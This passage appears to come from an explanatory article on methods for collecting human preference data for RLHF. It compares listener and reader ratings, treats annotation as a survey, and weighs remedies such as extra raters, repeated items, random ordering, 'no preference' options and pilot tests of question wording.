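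The medium also changed how people used the slider. When readers declared a winner, they placed the two replies 41.7 points apart on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. If a developer counts any gap under 30 points as a tie, that rule will discard far more real preferences from listeners than from readers. A more expressive voice seemed to close about 61% of the difference between the two groups, so the original voice's flat delivery may explain part of it. Longer replies got higher ratings in both groups, but length mattered about 40% more to readers, who could see at a glance how long a reply was.

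These listeners heard text that language models had written for reading, so replies written for speech might produce different results. But Broukhim and colleagues point out that developers of speech systems commonly convert text datasets to speech in the same way. If a developer also keeps the original preference labels, many of those labels may be wrong for people who hear the replies.

### Preference collection as a survey

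Survey researchers have long dealt with misleading questions, inattentive respondents and people who answer without having an opinion. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is partly a survey, because developers collect, filter and combine human judgements. They also compare it to content moderation, since the results determine what a model may say. They find current practice weak by the standards of survey research on several points, including whether the questions measure what developers claim and which population the answers represent.

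*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (2024) notes that a survey questions a sample of people to learn about a larger population. If annotation is treated as a survey, removing inconsistent annotators cleans the data but also changes whose opinions it represents. For example, a developer who drops the more lenient half of a panel can no longer describe the result as the view of the whole panel.

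Instructions deserve as much scrutiny as buttons and sliders. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers tell annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter or merge their disagreements. In effect, many annotators already receive a version of the training in the van experiments. If a guideline defines a helpful reply as a thorough one, annotators who prefer short replies will learn to pick long ones, and the reward model will learn length as a general human preference.

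People may also change their answers because they know what the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. An annotator who enjoys sarcasm might mark down a sarcastic reply because she doesn't want chatbots to be rude. The developer then learns how she thinks chatbots should behave, which is useful, but doesn't learn what she likes to read.

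D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public reports and documentation from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge these choices. Without seeing the annotators' instructions and screen, an outsider can't tell whether a preference for long replies came from the annotators or from the instructions.

### Which remedies work against which problem?

**More raters reduce random error.** In the audio study, a single reader's ratings had a reliability of only 0.24, and a single listener's 0.31. Three or four raters gave moderate reliability, and about nine came close to good reliability. Broukhim and colleagues found a possible way to reduce the cost of extra raters. When AI models gave two replies very different scores, human raters also tended to agree with one another. The researchers estimate that using two raters instead of three for such pairs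 would cut the cost of rating them by about a third. However, adding raters doesn't remove a consistent difference between listeners' and readers' answers.

**Repeated questions show how stable the answers are.** Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. Repeating one item in ten later on adds about 10% to the annotation work, far less than repeating everything. The repeats should include both identical items and reworded equivalents, because someone may answer identical items consistently and still be swayed by phrasing. Neither kind of repeat will reveal that two people understand "helpful" differently, since each can apply their own meaning consistently. To find this out, a developer has to ask annotators what they think the word means.

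**Random order cancels a bias towards one position.** People in the audio study rated the second reply about 2.6 points higher than the first, whether they read or listened. If reply A is really 2 points better than reply B, it ends up 0.6 points behind when it comes first and leads by 4.6 when it comes second. If each order occurs equally often, its average lead is the correct 2 points. But with binary choices and no other errors, half the people would pick each reply, and the pair would look like a tie. Because random order can hide a small real difference in this way, Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting ratings as well when people have to hear replies in sequence.

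**A "no preference" button separates weak opinions from missing ones.** Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which the distribution of answers changed dramatically once people could say "I don't know". Ou and colleagues found that people used "I don't know" far more often for texts when they had no way to record a tie, so one button can't record both answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count "no preference" as half a vote for each clip and leave out "can't tell". A tie shows that two options are worth about the same, while "can't tell" gives no information about either. If a developer records both as ties, the system will learn that options people didn't understand are equally good.

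**Pilot tests can catch a misleading question.** Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the two wordings for their first question experiment by voting on a list of candidates, and only one of the two had a significant effect. A question in their later experiment with tunnels moved people towards a rule it wasn't meant for. Before the main study, a developer can randomly assign two or three wordings to a small group and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the developer will know that the wording affects the result, though more data won't show which wording is right.
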